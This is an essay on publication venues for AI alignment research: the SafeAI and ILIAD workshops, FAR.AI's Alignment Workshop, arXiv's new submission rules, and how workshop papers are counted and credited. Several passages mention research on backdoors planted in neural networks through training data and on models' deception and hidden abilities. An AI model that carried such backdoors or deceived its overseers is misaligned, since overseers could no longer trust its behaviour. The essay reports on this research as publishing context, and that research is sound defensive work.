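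SafeAI published proceedings but was not much more selective than the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which accepted 65% of submissions in 2024. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, report that SafeAI accepted 25 of 44 submissions (57%). Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, report 28 acceptances from 48 submissions (58%). Only 17 of the 2023 submissions (35%) became full papers, and the other 11 accepted were posters.

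At least two reviewers read each paper and could see who had written it, which is a disadvantage for an unknown author. SafeAI also took anonymised papers, so a newcomer could avoid this problem, although reviewers may take a missing name as a sign of inexperience when most authors give theirs.

SafeAI's sessions had an unusual and rather good format. Authors spoke for five or ten minutes, then a discussant reviewed the session's papers critically in front of the audience and joined the authors in a debate. This meant that a beginner's paper had an assigned critic, whereas feedback at an ordinary poster session depends on who happens to stop.

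According to SafeAI's *Best Paper Award* description for 2022, the papers with the best review scores became award candidates. The workshop chairs voted during the meeting, and the winners got a certificate. Peter He, Borja León and Francesco Belardinelli won that year for a method that helps a reinforcement-learning agent avoid unsafe actions while it learns. The 2019 award went to a team from IBM Research for a way to detect backdoors, or Trojans, that an attacker plants in a neural network through its training data.

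Most of the people involved were safety engineers and academics. Of the eight organisers in 2023, five were at universities, one at a French research institute, one at the defence company Lockheed Martin and one at a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor known for his work on alignment, reviewed papers alongside people from Airbus, Audi, BMW and NASA. The programme had a panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment, but also a talk on driverless regional trains and papers on chest X-rays and medical devices. An alignment researcher could have learned a lot there about how engineers argue that a machine is safe enough to use, but would have met few people who could offer a job at an alignment nonprofit.

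The fifth edition, in February 2023, seems to have been the last at AAAI, and the series' website still advertises it. A different workshop, also called SafeAI (2026), scheduled its second edition for August 2026 in Amsterdam, at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI. In 2025, AAAI's main conference had a special track on alignment, whose papers fill a 586-page issue of the proceedings published by AAAI (2025).

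### Did the proceedings bring more readers?

The proceedings made the papers easier to find. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the 2022 volume as *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022). Scopus, a commercial citation database, has a record from the same CEUR series for *The IJCAI-23 Joint Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a related workshop at another conference. A fixed version also prevents the kind of confusion that the self-other overlap paper causes.

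It is much less clear that anyone read the papers because they appeared in proceedings. The IBM paper became a standard reference on backdoors, but it had been online as a preprint since November 2018, more than two months before the workshop. Nobody seems to have compared citations of SafeAI papers with those of similar papers from workshops without proceedings. Machine-learning researchers mostly find new work through preprints, so the proceedings probably drew little extra attention to the papers.

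### ILIAD's complaint about machine-learning venues

ILIAD is a conference in Berkeley for mathematical and conceptual work on alignment. The first one began in August 2024, was free to attend, and drew about 120 people. According to *Announcing ILIAD*, the organisers chose some topics in advance and left room for participants to run their own sessions. Topics included agent foundations, which studies what an agent is and how it should reason, and singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how networks learn. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the Safe ML authors, was among the announced speakers.

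Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, complain that alignment work at machine-learning conferences and inside companies leans heavily towards near-term concerns and questions that experiments can answer. They concede that some of this is justified, since researchers now have capable models to test. But they say that abstract and long-term work still lacks a good venue, and that much of it therefore ends up on internet forums or stays in private conversations. They think academics are partly right that alignment research is sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, and that alignment researchers are partly right that academia is slow and unwilling to face the hard problems.

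Safe ML had only a handful of long-term papers, which fits the complaint, but the imbalance began with what people submitted, not with reviewers rejecting good theory. NeurIPS did give a spotlight to AI Safety Camp's paper on Newcomblike environments.

A narrower complaint, that few conference reviewers know this literature well enough to check the work, is more convincing. Riedel's rule for the proceedings follows from it. Answering questions about them, he said ILIAD will probably review a paper if the topic is worth studying and no other venue could review it substantially better. That rule excludes almost all interpretability, which a large share of fellows work on.

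### Paying reviewers and publishing what they think

The first issue of the proceedings had nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. The editors randomly assigned each author two other papers to review, so authors often reviewed work outside their expertise. The editors found it hard to keep a consistent standard but were happy with the overall quality. For the second issue, tied to the August 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, they aimed for two months and redesigned the review process.

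Under the new plan, the editors would post submissions publicly and recruit suitable reviewers, and anyone else could send in an unsolicited review. Reviewers would start out anonymous. After writing a first report, each would see the other reports and the authors' replies, and they would discuss the paper in private. If the editors accepted it, one reviewer would write a "reviewer abstract" to appear beside the authors' own, and any reviewer could sign it. In *Announcing ILIAD2*, the organisers also promised a featured talk to authors with provisionally accepted papers.

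A useful review earned $200, an excellent one $400, and the reviewer abstract another $100. Negative reviews paid as much as positive ones. The organisers give the average cost in *An Alignment Journal*, a post on their later plans:

2.5 reviews × $300 + $100 for the reviewer abstract = about $850 per paper

At this rate, the ML Safety workshop's $100,000 in prize money would have covered about 118 papers, roughly the number it accepted. Paying this rate would not work for a popular workshop today. Reviews alone would have cost the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop about $600,000 for its 801 submissions.

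The proceedings are non-archival, despite the name. Authors may publish the same work elsewhere before or afterwards, as long as it isn't under review at another journal at the same time.

### What a reviewer abstract adds

One ODYSSEY paper comes from the University of Texas at Austin. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, ask when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, giving nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. Take two inputs and let k be the correlation between the values they produce at one layer of a very wide network. With suitably scaled weights, the correlation at the next layer is

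p₀ + p₁k + p₂k² + p₃k³ + …

The p's depend on the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. They are never negative and add up to one. The first, p₀, is zero only if the activation function averages zero over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve.

If p₀ is zero, the correlation shrinks towards zero with each layer, because k², k³ and so on are all smaller in size than k. If p₀ is positive, the correlation can't settle at zero, since even unrelated values become correlated at the next layer. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a positive average and pushes the correlation towards one. Subtracting that average, 1/√(2π), prevents this by making p₀ zero.

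The result matters for a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. Suppose that no input in some large set makes all of a random network's outputs negative, although by chance at least one almost certainly should. Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for networks, in which such a coincidence always has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and the check wrongly accepts explanations for at most 1% of random networks. If the conjecture is true, rare behaviour leaves a structure that researchers could hope to find; otherwise, networks that nobody can explain may be common.

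The paper's abstract states the result and the proposal. In a separate abstract, the anonymous reviewer adds that the result is "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one, and explains what the conjecture would mean for interpretability. Both points would help a reader decide whether to work through the proofs.

Daniel Herrmann wrote a signed abstract for Abram Demski's paper on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. Demski proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent would not want to rewrite itself. Herrmann warns, as authors rarely do in their own abstracts, that the theorems need strong assumptions, that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals.

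The organisers picked these examples to advertise the idea, so the average reviewer abstract may be worse. Authors also have to accept the text, which could have led to arguments or bland wording, but the organisers report very little conflict. The arrangement can also expose reviewers' misunderstandings. If the reviewer who misunderstood the AI Scientist's method had been required to describe it for publication, human authors would probably have noticed.

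The effect of the payments is less clear so far. Reviewers submitted their first reports promptly but replied more slowly after the conference. This might mean that ILIAD should pay for the whole discussion, or only that people work faster before a deadline. When the organisers described the experiment in April 2026, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers.

### From proceedings to a journal

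*Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*, the call for a conference planned for 150 to 200 people in August 2026, mentions no proceedings. Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are instead starting the Alignment Journal, a sister project that keeps the reviewer abstracts and pays reviewers more. They think about $3,000 per paper is reasonable. Under one possible scale, a reviewer would earn $1,500 for an excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished within two weeks and followed by the reviewer abstract.

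The journal is archival, unlike the proceedings, but substantially extended workshop papers are eligible. Kosoy is one of its eight senior editors. In *The Alignment Journal*, the editors ask for claims that would still matter if "any particular model, dataset, or benchmark" were deleted. They first invited selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

This is a reasonable standard for a theory journal, but it excludes much of what newcomers produce. The editors will normally decline benchmark papers without sending them for review, so Apart Research's DarkBench would not qualify. A fellowship paper that reports what a team found inside one model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish, would not qualify either.

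### The Alignment Workshop

The nonprofit FAR.AI runs a series of one- or two-day meetings called the Alignment Workshop. The conferences do not choose or host these meetings, and an invitation to one is not an acceptance at ICLR or ICML. They are easy to mistake for conference workshops because they often take place in the same city in the same week. FAR.AI held one in Singapore around ICLR in April 2025 (*Singapore Alignment Workshop*). The Seoul meeting was on 6 July 2026, four days before the ICML workshops began there, according to FAR.AI's list of its meetings, *Past Events*. Other meetings are held separately from the conferences, such as the one in London in March 2026, where FAR.AI counted more than 200 researchers, policymakers and practitioners (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026).

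FAR.AI chooses who attends the Alignment Workshop. Its *Events Expression of Interest Form* asks for a person's position, organisation and focus, though people without an employer may write "Independent". Double-blind review, by contrast, hides authors' identities from reviewers. The form also warns applicants not to expect a reply, whereas a rejected author at a conference workshop usually gets some comments to learn from.

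*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes the London meeting from the perspective of a newcomer, a former physicist on the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. Applicants had to explain their background, their goals and whom they hoped to meet. Roughly 15% of the ERA fellows who applied were invited, about four people, though by the same account the fellowship itself accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants.

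The fellow, a newcomer, had three or four scheduled one-to-one meetings a day at the event, plus many unplanned ones. The fellow's project was about whether "unlearning" methods remove dangerous knowledge from a model or only stop the model from showing it. The fellow asked many people why researchers usually study a model's activations, which change with every input, and not its weights. Some responded by asking what exactly the fellow was trying to find out, and the fellow found this more useful than an answer. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who then criticised the project as if reviewing a paper. Another attendee suggested a possible collaboration.

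That is probably better feedback than most workshop papers get, and it came before there was a paper to submit. But this account comes from one person who enjoyed the event, and the fellows who were turned down would describe it differently.

The Alignment Workshop meetings have talks but no call for papers. The Singapore meeting had 29 talks, with speakers including Yoshua Bengio and Jacob Pfau. Pfau had worked on the coin experiment at AI Safety Camp four years earlier. FAR.AI lists the talks publicly, but everything else is off the record by default, according to the rules in *London Alignment Workshop* and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. This lets people discuss doubts and unfinished results, but they leave with contacts and advice and nothing that a stranger could later read or check.

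### The three venues compared

ILIAD would have given a newcomer's theoretical paper the most careful reading, while SafeAI offered the most durable publication. The Alignment Workshop may have the most useful audience for finding a collaborator or a job, but it is the hardest of the three for a newcomer to enter.

| | SafeAI | ILIAD and its proceedings | Alignment Workshop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
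| Review | At least two reviewers, who could see authors' names | Two or three reviewers per paper, offered payment and anonymous unless they sign | None for papers; FAR.AI selects people |
| Publication record | Permanent proceedings, with an opt-out | Non-archival proceedings with reviewer abstracts | No papers; a public list of talks |
| Audience | Safety engineers and academics | Researchers in alignment theory | Researchers, companies and policymakers |
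| Openness to newcomers | Open submissions | Open submissions within a narrow scope; free tickets by application | By invitation, often with no reply |

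## Who counts a workshop paper, and for what

People who write workshop papers usually hope to get credit for them later from someone such as an admissions committee, an employer or a funder. Few of these seem to have written rules about workshop papers. The clearest rule comes from arXiv, the website where most machine-learning researchers post preprints, and it counts against workshops. Elsewhere, whoever reads the application decides, and the evidence consists of a few people's accounts and some studies of what happened to papers afterwards.

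### arXiv's rule on surveys and opinions

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that a journal or conference must now have peer-reviewed and accepted two kinds of computer science paper before arXiv will consider them: review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion (*Attention Authors*, 2025).

Acceptance at a workshop does not qualify. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion started by dw64 (2025) quotes arXiv as saying that workshop review "generally does not meet the same standard of rigor of traditional peer review".

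arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, as 404 Media reported, and blamed language models for making them easy to churn out. Strictly speaking, the rule was not new. arXiv had never officially taken these papers, but its moderators let some in when the subject was interesting and they knew the researcher. An unknown author probably benefited less from that discretion than a famous one.

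The change does not affect ordinary research papers, as The Decoder points out, so a fellowship team with an experiment can still post it without peer review. Moderators check that a submission looks like serious research, but they do not review it. It is a little odd that arXiv accepts these papers but refuses an argument that three workshop reviewers liked.

The rule mostly affects people who write about governance, policy and the concepts behind alignment. SoLaR had a track for such work, and the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop asked for position pieces. Hadfield and Clark's Safe ML paper on regulatory markets would probably count as a position paper today, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide to analysing existential risk might too. Alignment researchers used to encourage each other to post conceptual work on arXiv to reach people who never read the forums. Posting there is now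 difficult for anyone whose only acceptance is from a workshop.

Another route is the NeurIPS track for position papers, though it is not an easy option for people who rely on AI to write. Backlist's *NeurIPS position paper track cracks down on AI-generated submissions* (2026) describes how the 2026 track required authors to write their papers largely themselves, with AI only for tasks like copy-editing, and still found heavy AI use. The Stanford Digital Repository will give a preprint a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easier to cite, but only if the author is at Stanford. Anyone can get a DOI from a general repository such as Zenodo, but few machine-learning researchers would think to look for a paper there.

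arXiv's rule is crude, because it treats a workshop where specialists wrote three careful reviews like one where half the reviews contain text flagged as AI-generated. But arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and to tell the two apart they would have to investigate every workshop.

### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has also limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls these limits a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

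Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small group of authors for submitting many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope", a description that fits many honest workshop papers.

arXiv's monthly submission limit applies to the person who submits, not every author, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to avoid it by having different co-authors submit. Revised versions have a separate, looser limit. Rejected submissions count, as Avasthi (2026) points out, so if arXiv rejects a beginner's first paper, the beginner has still used half of that month's allowance.

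The limit alone will not affect someone who finishes a fellowship with one paper. It could matter when combined with a January 2026 rule that requires new authors to have an endorsement from someone who already posts on arXiv. An academic email address used to be enough, according to Gault. Independent researchers without one presumably had to find an endorser anyway, so the rule mostly put new students in the same position.

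Both groups now need to know someone who can post or endorse their papers. Neel Nanda had ten scholars at MATS in winter 2023–24. If each had finished a paper in the same month, he would have needed five months to post them all under the current limit, so he would do better to endorse one author per paper. A researcher who works alone and knows nobody in the field has no mentor to ask, and a workshop poster session is one of the few places where they might meet an endorser.

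Avasthi objects that arXiv based its limit on how much its volunteers can read, not on how much science people are doing. That is a fair complaint from a productive laboratory, but a newcomer with one paper probably gains more from a shorter queue than they lose by being unable to submit a third.

Newcomers have more to fear from arXiv's one-year ban on authors whose papers contain AI-invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. arXiv holds each author responsible for the whole paper, so one careless bibliography could presumably get a whole fellowship team banned.

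### Admissions, jobs and grants

Each department's PhD admissions committee makes its own decisions. Barr, a former professor who now works as an admissions consultant, writes in *How Admissions Committees Actually Evaluate Research Potential* that publications can strengthen an application, but that many applicants wrongly assume successful candidates already have a list of them.

The standard is higher in deep learning, where strong applicants to the top programmes often have a publication or two already. Applicants regularly worry online about whether a workshop paper counts as one. Some hear that workshop papers are worthless, others that people have got into top-five programmes with only workshop papers. Both could be true if committees mostly use a workshop paper to confirm what a professor has told them in a letter. A workshop paper would then help least for applicants with no such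 letter, who also have the fewest other ways to show they can do research.

For university jobs, the closest thing to a stated rule is ICLR's list of publications that qualify an author to review for its 2027 conference, which does not seem to include workshop papers. The list is for reviewing, not hiring, but many of the professors who accept such lists also sit on hiring committees. When NeurIPS was still called NIPS, one machine-learning researcher complained that the real discussions were increasingly happening at workshops, but workshops still didn't count. This is a participant's impression, not a department's policy, but it is consistent with the ICLR list.

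AI companies and safety nonprofits don't seem to publish rules about workshop papers. The MATS alumnus's workshop paper led to a job, which is evidence that someone valued it, but alumni whose papers made no difference had less reason to mention them.

The way alignment researchers judge papers is probably a fair guide to how some of them would judge an applicant. One researcher spent nine person-weeks on a forum post and thought it was not quite good enough to publish, but might be the start of a workshop paper. The same researcher regards peer review as a basic check that work is "real", meaning new, clearly written and above some minimum quality, at least in subjects that reviewers already care about. Another researcher expects that a huge share of conference papers will not replicate or are too artificial to be useful. An employer with that opinion would hardly distinguish between a workshop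 and the main conference, and would want to read the paper or set the applicant a task.

LASR and MATS already test at least some of their applicants, and a workshop paper would presumably meet MATS's informal requirement of some earlier research.

Grant makers don't seem to have a stated rule either. Programmes that depend on grants list workshop acceptances among their results, as Apart Research does for its hackathons, so they evidently expect funders to give them some weight. People on the alignment forums have argued about whether funders should push researchers to write conference papers. Critics say that a blog post takes far less time and might reach just as many machine-learning researchers, and that a preprint provides the academic style and something to cite without months of peer review. A workshop paper is a reasonable compromise, since it adds outside reviews to a preprint with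 a few weeks' delay. This compromise now works less well for conceptual research, because arXiv no longer accepts a workshop's review as sufficient for a position paper.

### 2,328 safety papers, none from workshops

Whether a paper shows up in statistics about the field depends partly on where it appeared. The bibliography dblp lists SafeAI's 2022 proceedings, but *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers ICLR from 2014 to 2024, excludes all papers from the conference's workshop tracks. A university ranking might make a different choice.

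A count of AI safety papers, published online in 2026, also excludes workshop papers. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the main conferences of ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and of NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four categories: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety.

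| Year | Safety share of main-conference papers | Number of safety papers | Papers on all subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

A model that reads only abstracts will misclassify some papers, especially at the border between safety and explainability. The compilers publish its reasoning for every paper but no error rate. However, it labelled only nine papers from 2019 as safety papers. Even if all nine were mistakes, it would have mislabelled one paper in 300 that year, and at that rate the whole dataset would contain fewer than 200 false positives. The rate may have risen since, as researchers began to mention safety in the abstracts of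 ordinary papers, but most of the growth in safety papers is probably real.

The early figures make the workshops look more important. In 2019 the one-day Safe ML workshop accepted five long-term papers, while the main conferences together had nine safety papers that year. The comparison is loose because the two counts use different definitions.

The count can also mislead readers about what safety researchers work on. Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers. The model assigned only 34 papers to scheming and deception, nine to control (using AI systems safely even if they are working against their users) and 26 to policy and governance. In 2024, the SoLaR workshop alone had about eight papers on deception, hidden abilities and models' awareness of themselves. The compilers acknowledge that much safety research appears as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts,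 which they did not count.

To find out who was behind the safety papers, the compilers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each paper they could retrieve for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. A language model checked the matches and picked one organisation as the lead. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed connection to a name on the list.

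MATS led the most papers (48), followed by the Mila institute (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The counting rules help MATS, because a fellowship gets credit even if the authors mention it only in the acknowledgements, while a company gets credit only if its staff led the work. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is credited on 120 papers and the Long-Term Future Fund on ten. These funding counts don't show whether a workshop paper helped anyone get the grant.

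The 600 is a minimum, because the compilers think they missed about 10% of affiliations and could not find organisations that were not on their list. The count also includes the big companies and an academic institute, so it does not measure independent research alone. A researcher living on savings belongs to no listed organisation, so the compilers cannot distinguish their paper from one by a professor with no connection to MATS.

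By this count, researchers outside these organisations now write most of the main-conference safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine papers were connected to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 were, or 16%. The listed groups publish far more than they used to, but everyone else's output has grown faster.

The dataset can't show how much independent groups rely on workshops. MATS claims 215 publications, but only 48 papers in the dataset have MATS as the leading organisation. Some of the others are probably listed under another organisation, and many presumably never went to a main conference. To find out, somebody would have to check the lists of accepted workshop papers against later conferences, looking for the same authors and similar titles. OpenReview has many of those lists, so this would be tedious but not especially hard.

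### Later publication and citations

Nobody seems to have published such a study for safety workshops, or a study of how often researchers cite safety workshop papers. Research on related subjects gives some idea of what these studies might find.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) follows papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, when 1,264 of 1,678 submissions were not presented at the conference. At least a third of these came out at other venues. The researchers found 427, including 72 at AAAI, 33 at ICML and 15 at a later NeurIPS. Another 177 existed only as arXiv preprints and 76 as PDFs with no venue. A workshop paper whose longer version a main conference has just rejected therefore still has a decent chance of formal publication, although workshop papers that nobody thought ready for a conference would presumably do worse.

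The best evidence on citations comes from natural language processing. In *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature*, Mohammad (2020) looked up nearly 27,000 papers from 1965 to 2016 on Google Scholar. The median paper had 12 citations. Journal articles were cited most, followed by papers from the five leading conferences, then workshop papers, then papers from the less selective conferences. Workshops also produced more papers with at least ten citations than any of the leading conferences did, partly because they published so many.

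Length also matters. At ACL, a leading conference, long papers received almost three times as many citations on average as short ones. So a four-page workshop paper would probably have fewer citations than a full conference paper even if reviewers had been equally strict about both.

The main difficulty in applying Mohammad's findings to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR is that they cover workshop papers in a permanent archive, the ACL Anthology, whereas non-archival papers are often published again. The situational awareness benchmark from SoLaR became a much larger NeurIPS paper, and most people will cite the NeurIPS version. If a workshop accepts 100 papers and the best 30 later become conference papers, comparing workshop papers with conference papers means comparing the other 70 with a group that includes those 30, which makes the workshop look worse than it was.

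*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) looks at machine-learning papers that somebody had tried to reproduce. Workshop papers had a lower citation rate, while technical reports, including preprints, showed no such difference. The researchers wonder whether people think less of a paper whose final venue is a workshop. If so, an author might attract more readers by leaving the workshop off the first page. But they also warn of bias in their data, in which journal papers did unusually well for a field that prefers conferences, so it would be unwise to act on this result alone.

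Workshop papers also read differently from conference papers. *What do writing features tell us about AI papers?* (2021) found that a computer can tell the two apart by features of the writing, partly because of the page limits. The same features predicted citations no better than guessing the average every time, so dismissing a paper because it reads like a workshop paper is probably a poor way to judge its influence.

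### The case for giving credit

The Hacker News commenter who quoted arXiv's rule disagreed with it, and thought that specialised workshops run by experts now usually give better reviews than conferences do. Some workshops do review carefully. *Generative AI for Education (GAIED)* (2024) describes a NeurIPS workshop that recruited over 50 reviewers for 48 submissions, hid the authors' names and got at least three reviews for every paper. In *New In ML*, Xu, Cohen and colleagues offer newcomers reviews from "top NeurIPS reviewers" at a workshop intended to get them into the next year's main conference.

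Main-conference review is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. In 2014 NeurIPS gave two committees the same 166 papers. They both accepted 22, both rejected 101 and disagreed on 43, according to *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020). On average, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* found no relation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the papers NeurIPS accepted that year. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports a somewhat better result for ICLR. It estimates the reproducibility of the conference's 2020 decisions at 66%, which it describes as surprisingly high given that ICLR accepted 26.5% of submissions.

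This weakens the case for ignoring workshops, but a noisy decision can still be informative. In the 2014 experiment, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 50% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 26% for a paper picked at random. The education workshop accepted 33 of its 48 submissions, or 69%. Even if its reviewers made no mistakes, acceptance would show only that a paper was not among the weakest 31%.

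Early feedback is a better argument for workshops, because authors are poor judges of their own work. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that authors at NeurIPS 2021 typically gave their papers about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the acceptance rate was about 26%. Beginners have even less experience to judge by, and a workshop can give them a stranger's opinion within a month.

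A workshop's specialist audience is also valuable, because an unknown author is easy to miss at a main conference. One regular visitor to main-conference poster sessions reads about 600 titles per session, shortlists 60, and visits perhaps 12 to 20 posters after reading the abstracts. Specialist workshops have fewer posters and more people who care about the subject. The same visitor says that by asking the author a question, he or she can often find out in under a minute whether a hidden assumption makes a result irrelevant.

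Feedback and a good audience are reasons for an author to go to a workshop, but they don't give an employer cause to be impressed that the author went. Credit has to come from what the reviewers' decision shows about the work, or from the work itself.

### The case against

The obvious complaint about workshop papers is that they are lightly reviewed. The AI Scientist's paper supports this, since none of its reviewers noticed that more than half the test set overlapped with the training data. Main-conference reviewers might have missed it too, because they don't normally rerun experiments either, but discussion with the authors would have given them more chances to find out that they had misunderstood the method.

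Standards also vary widely. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted 44% of submissions, while the evaluation workshop that took seven Algoverse papers accepted about 77%. Mohammad remarks that most workshops in language processing are generous on purpose, which is sensible if the aim is a good discussion but unhelpful to somebody reading a CV. This complaint is the hardest to answer, because an outsider usually can't tell how selective a workshop was. Organisers could help a lot by publishing how many papers they received and accepted, and how many reviews each paper got. Authors can name the workshop and mention any spotlight or prize.

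The lack of a permanent record is much easier to fix. ICLR makes its workshop papers public on OpenReview, and arXiv treats whatever it posts as part of the permanent scholarly record. An author can therefore post an experimental paper on arXiv and cite a particular version, but arXiv takes position papers only after a conference or journal has accepted them.

Most workshop papers are short. An employer who knows the subject can read four pages faster than they can find out how selective the workshop was, and will learn more from the reading. Admissions committees with hundreds of files and grant makers working outside their speciality have better reason to rely on the venue's name.

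Raffel worries that even main-conference acceptance, which has been a noisy but somewhat meaningful signal, may soon become meaningless as the number of papers grows. He suggests a conference with only invited talks, given by researchers whose work from the previous year or so has proved important. This would help good workshop papers, because the committee could judge them by how others had used them, regardless of where they first appeared. But the recognition would come too late for someone who finishes a fellowship in September and applies for jobs in October.
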